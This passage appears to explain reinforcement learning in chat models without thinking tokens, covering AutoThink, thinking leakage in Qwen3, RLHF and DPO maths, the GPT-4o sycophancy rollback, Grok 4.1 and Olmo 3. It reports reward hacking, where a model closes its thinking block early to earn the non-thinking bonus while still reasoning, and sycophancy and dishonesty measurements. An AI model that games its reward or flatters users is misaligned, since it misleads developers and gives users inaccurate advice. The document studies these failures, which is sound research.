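On an easy question with q = 1 and p = 0.95, the expected reward is 1.85 for answering directly and 1 for thinking. On a hard question with q = 0.8 and p = 0.2, it is −0.4 for answering directly and 0.8 for thinking. RL with this reward should therefore train the model to answer easy questions directly and think about hard ones.

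The program decides the mode from one token, so the model can write the closing marker first, have its reply counted as non-thinking, and then reason at length anyway. If that reasoning is right 80% of the time, its average reward is 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4, compared with 0.8 for the same reasoning inside a proper thinking block. Misplaced reasoning gets a higher reward whenever q, the probability of a correct answer, is above one half. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through behaviour that the designers did not intend.

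Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, found that AutoThink still reasoned in answers that counted as non-thinking. After the first of its three training stages, these answers averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME 2024 problems, compared with 11,976 for answers that counted as thinking. In one example, the model closes the thinking block at once, works through the problem with "Wait" and "Alternatively", writes the closing marker a second time, and then gives the correct answer.

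Earlier methods had tried to prevent this. Thinkless first used SFT to establish the format of each mode, on about two million examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, some 50 times as many as the RL stage used. After SFT, the model scored only about 10% on AIME 2024. AdaptThink set one maximum length for all non-thinking answers. But a model can think about a trivial sum in fewer tokens than it needs to write out a direct solution to an exam problem, so a limit low enough to catch hidden thinking on easy problems also rejects direct solutions to hard ones.

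Gan and colleagues set a separate limit for each question. In a thinking reply, the solution after the closing marker contains no exploration, so its length is a fair estimate of how long a direct answer should be. The model answers each training question several times. If h₁ to hₙ are the lengths of the solutions in the replies that used thinking, the limit for the non-thinking replies is

L = 2 × (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n.

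If no reply used thinking, the limit L is 1,000 tokens. A non-thinking reply longer than L earns −2, whether it is right or wrong. For example, if three thinking replies end in solutions of 400, 500 and 600 tokens, L is 1,000. A correct non-thinking reply of 900 tokens then earns 2, and a correct one of 3,000 tokens earns −2.

They tested the method mainly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, using five sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%, and the average reply shrank by 54%, from 12,736 tokens to 5,893. The paper gives the reduction as 46.2%, but that is the share that remained. Non-thinking answers averaged 837 tokens, and fewer than 10% of them contained words such as "Wait". When the researchers removed the length limit from the reward, the share of non-thinking answers containing such words on three of the sets rose from 3.9%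 after 100 training steps to 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500.

On the hardest problems, replies became shorter mostly because the model thought more briefly. On AIME 2024, the trained model skipped thinking in only 1.7% of its replies, yet its average reply was half as long as before. Training limited replies to 16,000 tokens, which may have discouraged very long reasoning. On Minerva, one of the five sets, a larger model with 7 billion weights skipped thinking in 58% of its replies, compared with 11% for the small one.

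The training data was all mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, the small model used half as many tokens as before, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 36.9% to 35.9%. Counting words like "Wait" is a crude way to detect hidden thinking, because a model could learn to explore without using them. The length limit helps because it does not depend on which words the model uses.

### Thinking leakage

AutoThink's reward included a bonus for the non-thinking label, which explains why the model reasoned in responses it had labeled non-thinking. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning shifted in a similar way when the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

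The researchers further trained the released Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights in non-thinking mode, using GRPO on mathematics problems. In each step, the model answered 256 problems five times. They then tested the models, still in non-thinking mode, on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with two attempts per problem and up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

For the 8B model, accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, but its answers also grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and reflection words per answer rose from 1.3 to 13. Before this training, the model had already scored 0.74 on the same problems in thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues suspected that RL had mainly made the existing thinking ability available in the non-thinking mode. They call this thinking leakage, though a developer could report the same gain as better reasoning without thinking.

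| Measure | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, before and after RL (tokens) | 2,700 → 7,200 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,500 → 4,700 |
| Reflection words per answer, before and after | 1.3 → 13.0 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 3.3 |
| Think win rate after RL | 94% | 86% | 84% |
| Activation shift after RL | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Original model's accuracy with thinking on | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

The think win rate uses the original model to measure how much an answer looks like thinking. The model reads the answer twice, once after the prompt that turns thinking on and once after the prompt that turns it off. For an answer y, the score is

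s(y) = (1/|y|) Σ [ln P(yₜ | thinking prompt) − ln P(yₜ | non-thinking prompt)],

where |y| is the number of tokens, the sum runs over all of them, and each probability also takes into account the tokens before yₜ. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.02 after the thinking prompt and 0.002 after the other, it adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the sum. Many tokens are about equally likely after both prompts and add almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues then pair answers from the trained model with non-thinking answers from the original one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the trained model's answer has the higher score, counting ties as half. It starts at 50% by construction, and the original model's real thinking text gets 100%.

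A win rate of 94% means the trained model's answers nearly always scored higher, but it doesn't measure by how much. The activation shift helps with that. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it reads text. The researchers took the average difference between the original model's activations in the two modes, on the same text, and measured how far RL had moved the model in that direction. A value of 0 means no movement, and 1 means the full distance between the two modes. The 8B model moved 0.56 of the way. It also moved by a similar amount in other directions, so RL did more than push it towards thinking.

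By these measures, the trained model resembles its own thinking mode. Its accuracy might still have come from something other than leakage, so the researchers tried to change the leakage directly.

One test scaled the change that RL had made to the weights. If W is the original weights and ΔW is the change, the model after RL is W + ΔW. The test used W + cΔW for values of c above 1, without any more training. The 8B model's accuracy was 0.57 at c = 1.5, 0.69 at c = 2 and 0.72 at c = 3, then fell as more answers ran out of tokens. It never exceeded the original thinking mode's 0.74. The scaled models also began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, although the prompt had already closed one. The marker appeared in 51% of answers at c = 3, while the original model never wrote it in 1,260 non-thinking answers. When a scaled model wrote the marker, it typically came 91% of the way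 through the answer, compared with 92% in real thinking mode.

This is strong evidence about the direction of the change but weaker evidence about its limit. The researchers tried many values of c on the same 90 problems, so the best scores are somewhat inflated. A model at c = 3 is also far from any model that training produced, so its failure to score above 0.74 does not rule out that longer or different RL could teach the model something new.

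The activation swap tested the trained model without retraining it. At every layer except the last, the researchers found the eight directions in which the original model's activations differed most between thinking and non-thinking modes. While the trained model wrote answers, the original model read the same tokens. At each token, the researchers replaced the trained model's activations with the original model's along those eight directions only. Accuracy fell from 0.411 to 0.244. The original model scored 0.189 in this experiment, so the swap removed 0.167 of the 0.222 gain from RL, or 75%. Answers also shortened from about 7,000 tokens to 4,200.

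The reverse swap, from the trained model into the original, raised the original's accuracy to 0.300, half of the gain. The same swaps along eight random directions removed none of the gain, and swaps along the eight directions in which the original's activations varied most removed 22%. Zhu and colleagues chose the main comparison before seeing any AIME results, so they couldn't have picked the most favorable one afterwards. The exact share is still uncertain, because with 180 answers in each condition, a score near 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.04 if the answers are independent.

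The researchers also tested attention heads, the parts of the network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The prompts for the two modes differ only in the empty thinking block, so the model has to use that block to determine that it should answer directly. Few heads attend to it strongly. When the researchers prevented the 5% of heads that attend to it most from reading it, the original 8B model moved 0.78 of the way to its thinking mode on the activation measure. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads moved it 0.03 of the way. RL seems to act through the same heads. Replacing the output of one of them in the original model with its output after RL produced 44% of the shift that RL had caused at that depth in the network.

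Rewarding correct answers has this effect because GRPO also reinforces the style of those answers a little each time. Zhu and colleagues had the original 8B model answer 256 training questions 20 times each, and divided the answers to each question into groups of five, as GRPO does. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the right ones looked slightly more like thinking, with win rates 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points higher. A single update computed from these answers moved the model towards thinking. When the researchers shuffled the rewards within each group, the update moved it slightly the other way.

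Leakage does not explain the whole gain. Zhu and colleagues added the thinking direction to the original 8B model's activations, with no RL. At full strength, this raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.60, which supports the idea that the model already had the ability. At half strength, the model wrote about as many reflection words as the RL-trained model but scored 0.29 to that model's 0.43. RL evidently added something besides more reflection, perhaps better-timed reflection or more reliable intermediate steps.

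The results make it hard to treat the two modes of a hybrid model as separate policies (ways of choosing outputs), because training one mode changes how much of the other's ability appears in it. A higher score with thinking off may therefore come from longer reasoning in the non-thinking answers. The results also don't establish what role RL played in creating the thinking ability, because Qwen had distilled all three models from larger ones.

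They also don't show that commercial non-thinking modes leak to the same extent. The models are small by current standards, the problems are all mathematical, and outsiders added the RL after release, with a reward that ignored length. Qwen's own general RL rewarded the model for following the non-thinking flag and included many tasks where long reasoning helps little. During that stage, Qwen3-32B's non-thinking AIME score rose only from 28.5 to 31.0.

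## Reinforcement learning from human preferences in chat models

Most requests to a chatbot, such as drafting an email, giving advice about a landlord, or summarizing a meeting, have no answer that a program could check, so developers train models on them with rewards based on human preferences. This works even for a model that never writes thinking tokens, because the reward applies to the model's reply.

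### From ratings to scores

The reward model in RLHF learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers. If it gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the gap between the scores predicts the choice:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Developers fit the reward model with the same kind of penalty as in pretraining, −ln P, where P is now the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B, and the correction to the scores is larger in the second case. Over many ratings, the gap between the scores comes to match the split among raters. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A, A ends up about 1 point ahead.

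The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged. A reward of 4 therefore has meaning only in comparison with the reward of another answer.

### The objective

Developers could simply train the chat model to get the highest score possible. But a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that raters compared, and a chat model under enough pressure tends to find odd text that scores well and that nobody would like. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

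maximise E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced, and π is the model in training. E[r(y)] is the average reward over the answers y that π writes. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the two models' probabilities differ:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The divergence between π and π₀ is zero when the models agree, and it grows as π favours answers that π₀ would rarely have written. β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

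This objective has an exact solution. The best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and β is 0.5. A's probability is then multiplied by e² (about 7.39) relative to B's, so the best model writes A about 88% of the time (7.39/8.39) and B about 12%.

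If A's reward is 1 and B's is 0, the model still doesn't choose A every time, because the objective is the average reward minus a penalty. At 50/50, the average reward is 0.5 and the penalty is 0, so the objective is 0.50. At 100/0, the reward is 1 and the penalty is 0.35, so the objective is 0.65. At 88/12, the reward is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.16, so the objective is 0.72, the highest of the three.

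A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model. With the same reward gap, the model writes A 62% of the time at β = 2 and almost always at β = 0.1. If the starting model wrote A only 1% of the time, the same gap at β = 0.5 would raise that to 7%. SFT and pretraining therefore have a large influence on what preference training can achieve.

Real models have too many possible replies for anyone to compute the solution directly, so developers approach it in small training steps and stop short of the optimum.

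### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI described this kind of training in unusual detail after it made GPT-4o sycophantic. GPT-4o was a chat model that answered without thinking tokens. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to it in ChatGPT, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that it post-trains the model again for each update, starting with a pretrained base model, applying SFT and then running RL with several reward signals.

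OpenAI says that when choosing those signals, it considers factors such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The relative weight of each signal shapes how the trained model behaves.

The update that reached all users on 25 April changed several things, including how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy is the tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

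Adding a new reward signal can make a model more flattering. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs ratings favour the flattering answer by 1 point. With the primary signal alone, β = 0.5 and a 50/50 start, the model gives the candid answer 88% of the time. If the developer weights the primary signal at 0.4 and the thumbs ratings at 0.6, the candid answer trails by 0.2 points and the model gives it 40% of the time. This drop comes entirely from the weighting, and most of the thumbs data could still be useful.

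According to OpenAI, the resulting ChatGPT model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company considered this a safety concern, partly because people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests showed no problem, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

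The user trial was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that RL had just trained to earn thumbs-ups would be expected to do well on these measures, even if it did so by flattering users.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the fault was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model is given before each conversation. This quickly removed much of the harm but did not change the weights that RL had produced. On Monday OpenAI began replacing those weights by returning users to the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

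In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. It later also committed to testing for sycophancy before each launch and to treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

OpenAI's own description of the procedure is good evidence that RL shaped a non-thinking model, but weaker evidence about which change caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says each change may have contributed once they were combined. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed.

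### Grok 4.1

OpenAI had several kinds of RL signals for GPT-4o, but human preferences are expensive to collect, and a small reward model can miss a great deal. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (November 2025) describes how the company used the large-scale RL infrastructure behind its reasoning model Grok 4 to improve the new model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. No program can check those qualities, so xAI used advanced reasoning models as the reward models, which evaluated and iterated on responses at scale without a person in the loop.

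This training falls between RLVR and RLHF. It isn't RLVR because a grader's opinion of an answer's personality is not a verifiable reward. It would fully qualify as RLHF only if xAI had fitted the grader to human preferences, and xAI does not say whether it did. Human preferences can still influence the training through the grader's instructions and training data.

Grok 4.1 comes in two configurations, one that thinks before answering and one that uses no thinking tokens. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports supervised fine-tuning and RL on human feedback, verifiable rewards and model-based graders. It describes this training for Grok 4.1 as a whole, not separately for the non-thinking configuration. The word "configurations" suggests that both use the same weights, but xAI doesn't confirm this or say what share of the RL used non-thinking answers.

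On LMArena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for one, Grok 4.1 scored 1465 without thinking and 1483 with it. LMArena converts rating gaps into probabilities with the same curve as a reward model, on a different scale, and an 18-point lead means that voters would choose the thinking answer only about 53% of the time. xAI says that the non-thinking configuration outranked every other company's reasoning models on that leaderboard. During a two-week trial on live traffic, users preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous production model in 64.78% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.6 in the formula above.

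The model's sycophancy scores got worse. xAI measured this by asking questions that included a wrong suggestion from the user, such as a guess that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen, and counting how often the model accepted the suggestion. It also tested for lying by comparing what the model said under pressure with what it said when it had no reason to lie.

| Measure (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, thinking | Grok 4.1, non-thinking |
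|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Dishonesty rate | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

xAI also trained the model to be less sycophantic and reports that this lowered the rate. So Grok 4.1 ended up more than twice as sycophantic as Grok 4 in both configurations, despite training against it. RL on personality and helpfulness is an obvious suspect after GPT-4o. But xAI published no rates for the stages in between, and it changed more than the RL.

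Each of the two configurations did better on some measures. The non-thinking configuration was slightly more sycophantic than the thinking one, but it carried out fewer malicious tasks when using tools (4% against 14%), and attackers who hid instructions in its input succeeded less often (1% against 5%). Thinking can change how a model behaves even when the developer describes only one training process.

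### What OpenAI discloses about its Instant models

OpenAI has published less about the training of its more recent chat models than it did after the GPT-4o incident. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced a new default model for ChatGPT on 5 May and called Instant the "daily driver for hundreds of millions of people". The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists data sources including the public internet, outside partners, users and human trainers, but does not mention RL.

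In the card for the larger GPT-5.5, however, OpenAI writes that its reasoning models "are trained to reason through reinforcement learning". The Instant card doesn't mention RL, but this doesn't show that the Instant model was trained without it. The card doesn't mention SFT either, and nobody would infer that OpenAI had skipped SFT.

The rest of the Instant card gives a reason to suspect RL on reasoning somewhere in the model's history. OpenAI deploys GPT-5.5 Instant at a low reasoning effort, but it ran the cybersecurity tests at a higher one to find the model's maximum capability. In those tests, the model closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, although it was much weaker than GPT-5.5 on long tasks. A model with no training in long reasoning would be unlikely to match GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI doesn't say whether the ability came from the model's own RL or from imitating another model.

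By late 2026, "Instant" was a setting in ChatGPT. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI grouped it with the lowest reasoning settings, which it tests for safety because they account for the vast majority of usage. Mondo's *ChatGPT dobio novi AI model* reported that when GPT-6.2 reached paying customers in November, they could choose between Instant, Medium, High and Extra High. An article on the release from the Polish site GeekWeek, *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, repeated OpenAI's standard description of reasoning models trained with RL. If all four settings use the same weights, that RL also affects Instant.

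OpenAI's release notes also describe this GPT-6.2 model as "tuned for everyday conversation", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. Such tuning usually means more preference training, but the phrase could also refer to SFT or DPO.

### Whether DPO is reinforcement learning

DPO reaches much the same destination as RLHF without a reward model. The solution to the RLHF objective turns rewards into probabilities, and DPO uses that relation backwards, reading a reward out of the probabilities:

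r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

An answer has a positive reward if training has made it more likely than in the starting model. In the earlier example, training raised A from 50% to 88% and lowered B from 50% to 12%. The formula gives A a reward of 0.28 and B −0.72, so the gap is 1 again.

DPO puts this implicit reward into the preference formula and trains the chat model directly to predict which answer in each pair the judge marked as better. If the judge marks A as better than B in 73% of the pairs, the penalty is lowest when A's implicit reward is about 1 higher than B's. With β = 0.5, a model that starts at 50/50 between A and B ends up at 88/12, the same split RLHF would produce.

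The best argument for counting DPO as RL is that the two methods share an objective and, in a case this simple, a solution. Both also train a model on judgments of whole answers, which pretraining does not do.

The argument against counting DPO as RL is that a model trained with DPO never learns from scores on its own new answers. Under RL, a model can find an approach that nobody showed it and be rewarded for it, while DPO uses only the pairs in its dataset. A flaw in a reward model also can't push a DPO-trained model towards strange text in the same way, because DPO doesn't involve searching for high-scoring answers.

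Some recipes fall in between, such as the one for Tülu 3, an open model whose preference pairs came partly from the model being trained and partly from other models. Generating new pairs after each round of DPO would be very close to RL.

A model post-trained only with SFT and one round of DPO still counts as a non-RL model, but for people who care about how preference training changes behaviour, the distinction between RL and non-RL models may matter less than it seems.

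### Where Olmo 3 became sycophantic

Researchers can study each stage of Olmo 3's training separately because its developers released the training data and checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of RLVR. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version at all three points in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*.

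The researchers chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. After the correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. They instructed the model to reply with the answer alone, so it could not reason in the reply.

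The model gave in to users 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through RLVR. Someone who compared only the base and finished models would probably blame RL for the finished model's tendency to give in, because RL was the last training stage.

The researchers traced the rise to the models that wrote the DPO pairs. Olmo 3's developers produced about half of the pairs with delta learning, in which a strong model, Qwen3-32B, writes the preferred answers and a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes the rejected ones. The student is meant to learn from the difference in quality, but the two models also differ in other ways. Qwen3-32B gave way to the user 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

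| Training after SFT | Rate of giving way |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| The full set of DPO pairs | 32% |
| Delta learning pairs only | 35% |
| Delta learning pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |

Swapping the labels so that the weak model's answers counted as better nearly eliminated the behaviour. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

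When the researchers trained the SFT model to imitate only the preferred answers, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as under DPO. Six other methods that learn from both preferred and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO did. Comparing good answers with bad ones seems to exaggerate any differences between their authors.

This data didn't fit a more familiar explanation, in which the preferred answers agree with users more often, the reward model learns that agreement is good, and RL then amplifies it. Blank and colleagues cite a proposal of this kind for RLHF. A language model acting as judge found agreement with the user in 5.93% of the preferred answers and 6.41% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and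 the model didn't wrongly give in to any of those corrections.

No small group of bad examples was responsible for the behaviour. The researchers removed up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had flagged as most closely tied to it, and the rate didn't fall. A random 75,000 of the delta learning pairs were enough to produce the full effect. A developer searching the data for flattery would have found almost nothing to remove.

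DPO does not always increase sycophancy. In Tülu 3, sycophancy fell slightly from SFT to DPO. Its developers had GPT-4-class judges pick the better answer from a varied pool of models, so the preferred answers did not all come from one teacher. When Blank and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 SFT model on delta learning pairs instead, its sycophancy rate more than doubled.

The study covers one narrow behaviour in two families of small models, with 7 or 8 billion weights. Giving way on a multiple-choice question is different from encouraging a user's anger, as GPT-4o did. The rates for Olmo 3 and Grok 4.1 are not comparable, because xAI's test used a single message with no later objection from the user.

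It also leaves open where the teacher's tendency came from. Qwen3-32B had already been through RL, including a stage with a reward model fitted to human preferences. Through DPO, Olmo 3 may have picked up a tendency that RL had strengthened in Qwen3-32B, or one that came from Qwen's SFT data. Blank and colleagues did not test the teachers at earlier stages of training.

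## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in chat models that do not think

The version of Olmo 3 that Blank and colleagues tested is a chat model that writes no thinking tokens, yet its training ended with RLVR. Developers use RLVR most heavily on reasoning models, but the term comes from work on an ordinary chat model. The procedure works on any model whose answers a program can check.

### One step of GRPO

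Most open recipes now run RLVR with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method Qwen used for its reasoning RL. If a weaker model attempts the earlier train question eight times and three attempts end in 16:25, those three earn a reward of 1 and the other five earn 0.

The training program first works out the group's average reward, which is 3/8, or 0.375. It then subtracts that average from each reward to get the attempt's advantage:

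Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₈).

Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The eight advantages add up to zero.

The program then adjusts the weights so that tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in the others become less probable. In simplified form, it tries to increase

J = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ [π(yᵢₜ) / π_old(yᵢₜ)],

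where yᵢₜ is token t of attempt i, π_old is the model that wrote the attempts, π is the model after the update, and N is the number of tokens in all the attempts together. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 and an update would raise it to 0.22, a ratio of 1.1. In a correct attempt this adds 0.0625 to the sum, and in a wrong attempt it takes away 0.0375.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a useful habit only through its total advantage across attempts. Suppose four of the eight attempts began by converting 95 minutes to an hour and 35, and three of those were right, while the other four guessed a time at once and were all wrong. The advantages for starting with the conversion add up to 3 × 0.625 − 0.375 = +1.5, and those for starting with a guess add up to 4 × (−0.375) = −1.5. The conversion becomes more likely even though one attempt that used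 it failed.

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The Allen Institute for AI, the American non-profit that develops Olmo, drops these groups of attempts and draws new questions until the batch is full (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.484 in the example, so the advantages would become +1.29 and −0.77. Olmo 3's developers left out this step because it inflates the advantages on questions that are much too hard or much too easy. If one of eight attempts is correct, its advantage is 0.875, and if four are correct, each has an advantage of 0.5. Division would raise these to 2.65 and 1.

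They also removed the KL penalty used in ordinary RLHF, and report that training stayed stable and the model didn't over-optimise. A clipping rule still limits each update. OLMo 2, the previous generation, used a similar rule with a 20% limit, so a token that started with a probability of 0.50 earned no further credit above 0.60.

None of these steps requires a thinking block. An attempt can contain 10,000 tokens of exploration before the answer, or three lines of working in the reply itself.

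### Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

*Tulu 3* (November 2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Other researchers had already trained models this way on mathematics alone. *Tulu 3* made it the last stage in training a general chat model, after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and added instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Scores rose on targeted tests such as GSM8K, which consists of school-level math word problems, while performance on other tasks held steady.

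They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO also compares each reward with an expected reward, but it uses a second network, the value function, to predict that expected reward. If the value function predicts 0.4 for the train question, a correct answer has an advantage of roughly 0.6. GRPO gets the expected reward from the other attempts, so it needs no second network, but the model has to answer every question several times.

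Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, repeated the recipe on four sizes of chat model. They used PPO for the models with 7 and 13 billion weights and GRPO for those with 1 and 32 billion. The largest model generated 16 answers to each prompt. The prompts were training questions from GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark, and instructions with checkable constraints. The table shows scores before and after RLVR. The average covers ten tests, including general knowledge, safety and chat.

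| OLMo 2 model | Average | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 40.6 → 42.7 | 59.0 → 68.3 | 14.1 → 20.7 |
| 7B | 55.9 → 56.5 | 82.6 → 85.1 | 30.3 → 32.5 |
| 13B | 62.0 → 63.4 | 82.3 → 87.4 | 35.2 → 39.2 |
| 32B | 68.8 → 68.8 | 85.7 → 87.6 | 46.8 → 49.7 |

RLVR improved mathematics scores at every model size, but changed the average scores by about two points at most. DPO, the previous training stage, had raised the same averages by 3.7 to 7.1 points. At 32B, the safety score fell from 91.9 to 85.9 as mathematics improved. The mathematics gains are also fairly narrow evidence, because the model was trained on questions from the training sets of the same two benchmarks.

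The 13B model needed three rounds of RLVR. After the first, on the full mixture, its mathematics scores were below those of an earlier development model. The team ran a second round on GSM8K alone and a third on MATH alone, and scores rose each time.

In the PPO runs, answers could be at most 2,048 tokens long, and any answer still unfinished at that limit received a penalty of 10. That left room for a worked solution, but not for the long searches that reasoning models carry out.

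### Two Olmo 3 models from one base

Olmo 3 allows a closer comparison because its developers made a thinking model and a non-thinking one from the same base model, at both 7 and 32 billion weights, and ran RL on both. Olmo 3 Think writes long reasoning before its answer, while Olmo 3 Instruct, which Ettinger and colleagues call "a non-reasoning model", answers directly. They designed it for everyday requests, such as advice and looking up information, where a quick reply is more useful than extended reasoning.

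Despite that description, Instruct's training included a great deal of reasoning. Its SFT started from Olmo 3 Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had been trained to imitate over two million examples of long reasoning, most of them written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. At the 7B size, this first round of SFT covered 45.4 billion tokens, and the later round on direct answers covered 3.4 billion.

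The team tested this head start on an intermediate 7B model, where it raised the average over ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8. MATH rose from 60.3 to 65.9 and coding scores also improved, while the general chat score stayed the same. Answers were hardly longer and contained no leftover thinking text. Imitating long reasoning had therefore improved the model's short answers before it had any RL of its own.

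Both models then went through DPO and RL. The RL prompts covered four domains.

| Domain | Prompts for Instruct | Prompts for Think | How the program scores an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64,000 | 30,186 | 1 if the result matches the known answer, otherwise 0 |
| Instructions with constraints | 38,000 | 30,186 | 1 if the answer meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Coding | 20,000 | 23,110 | By running the code on test cases |
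| General chat | 49,950 | 21,387 | A language model gives a score from 0 to 1 |
| Total | 171,950 | 104,869 | |

The mathematics checker uses software that recognises equivalent expressions, so a model that writes 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2 is still rewarded. Prompts in the second domain contain up to five constraints, and an answer is rewarded only if it meets all of them. For code, the team tried both an all-or-nothing reward and one based on the percentage of tests passed.

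General chat, which made up 29% of the Instruct prompts, doesn't fit the definition of RLVR. The judge was Qwen3-32B, a hybrid model run with thinking turned off. It scored each answer for helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and similar qualities, sometimes with a reference answer to compare against. GRPO treats these scores like any other reward, so an answer that scores 0.8 in a group averaging 0.6 has an advantage of +0.2. Ettinger and colleagues describe the stage as a mixture of verifiable and judge-based rewards, and the judge-based part is closer to xAI's training of Grok 4.1 than to checking sums.

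The developers took several steps to keep Instruct's answers short. In the DPO data for chat, they removed pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens, because judges tend to prefer longer answers and the model would have learned to ramble. During RL, they limited answers to about 8,000 tokens for the 7B model and 16,000 for the 32B model. They ran RL from two different DPO versions and picked the final model by average score, answer length and a "vibe test", in which staff tried out the model.

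Shortening the answers lowered mathematics scores after DPO, as Ettinger and colleagues expected. But after RL, the model that had started with shorter answers performed better, and its training ran more smoothly. The researchers suspect that a concise model can fit more useful work into each attempt under a fixed length limit.

### What RL added at each stage

The next table gives scores for the 32B Instruct model, released as Olmo 3.1, at each of its three stages of post-training. It also includes Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off, which the same team tested in the same way. IFBench, like IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions with constraints, and PopQA tests knowledge of obscure facts. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare chat answers.

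| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Qwen3-32B, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 84.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 | 27.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 21.3 |
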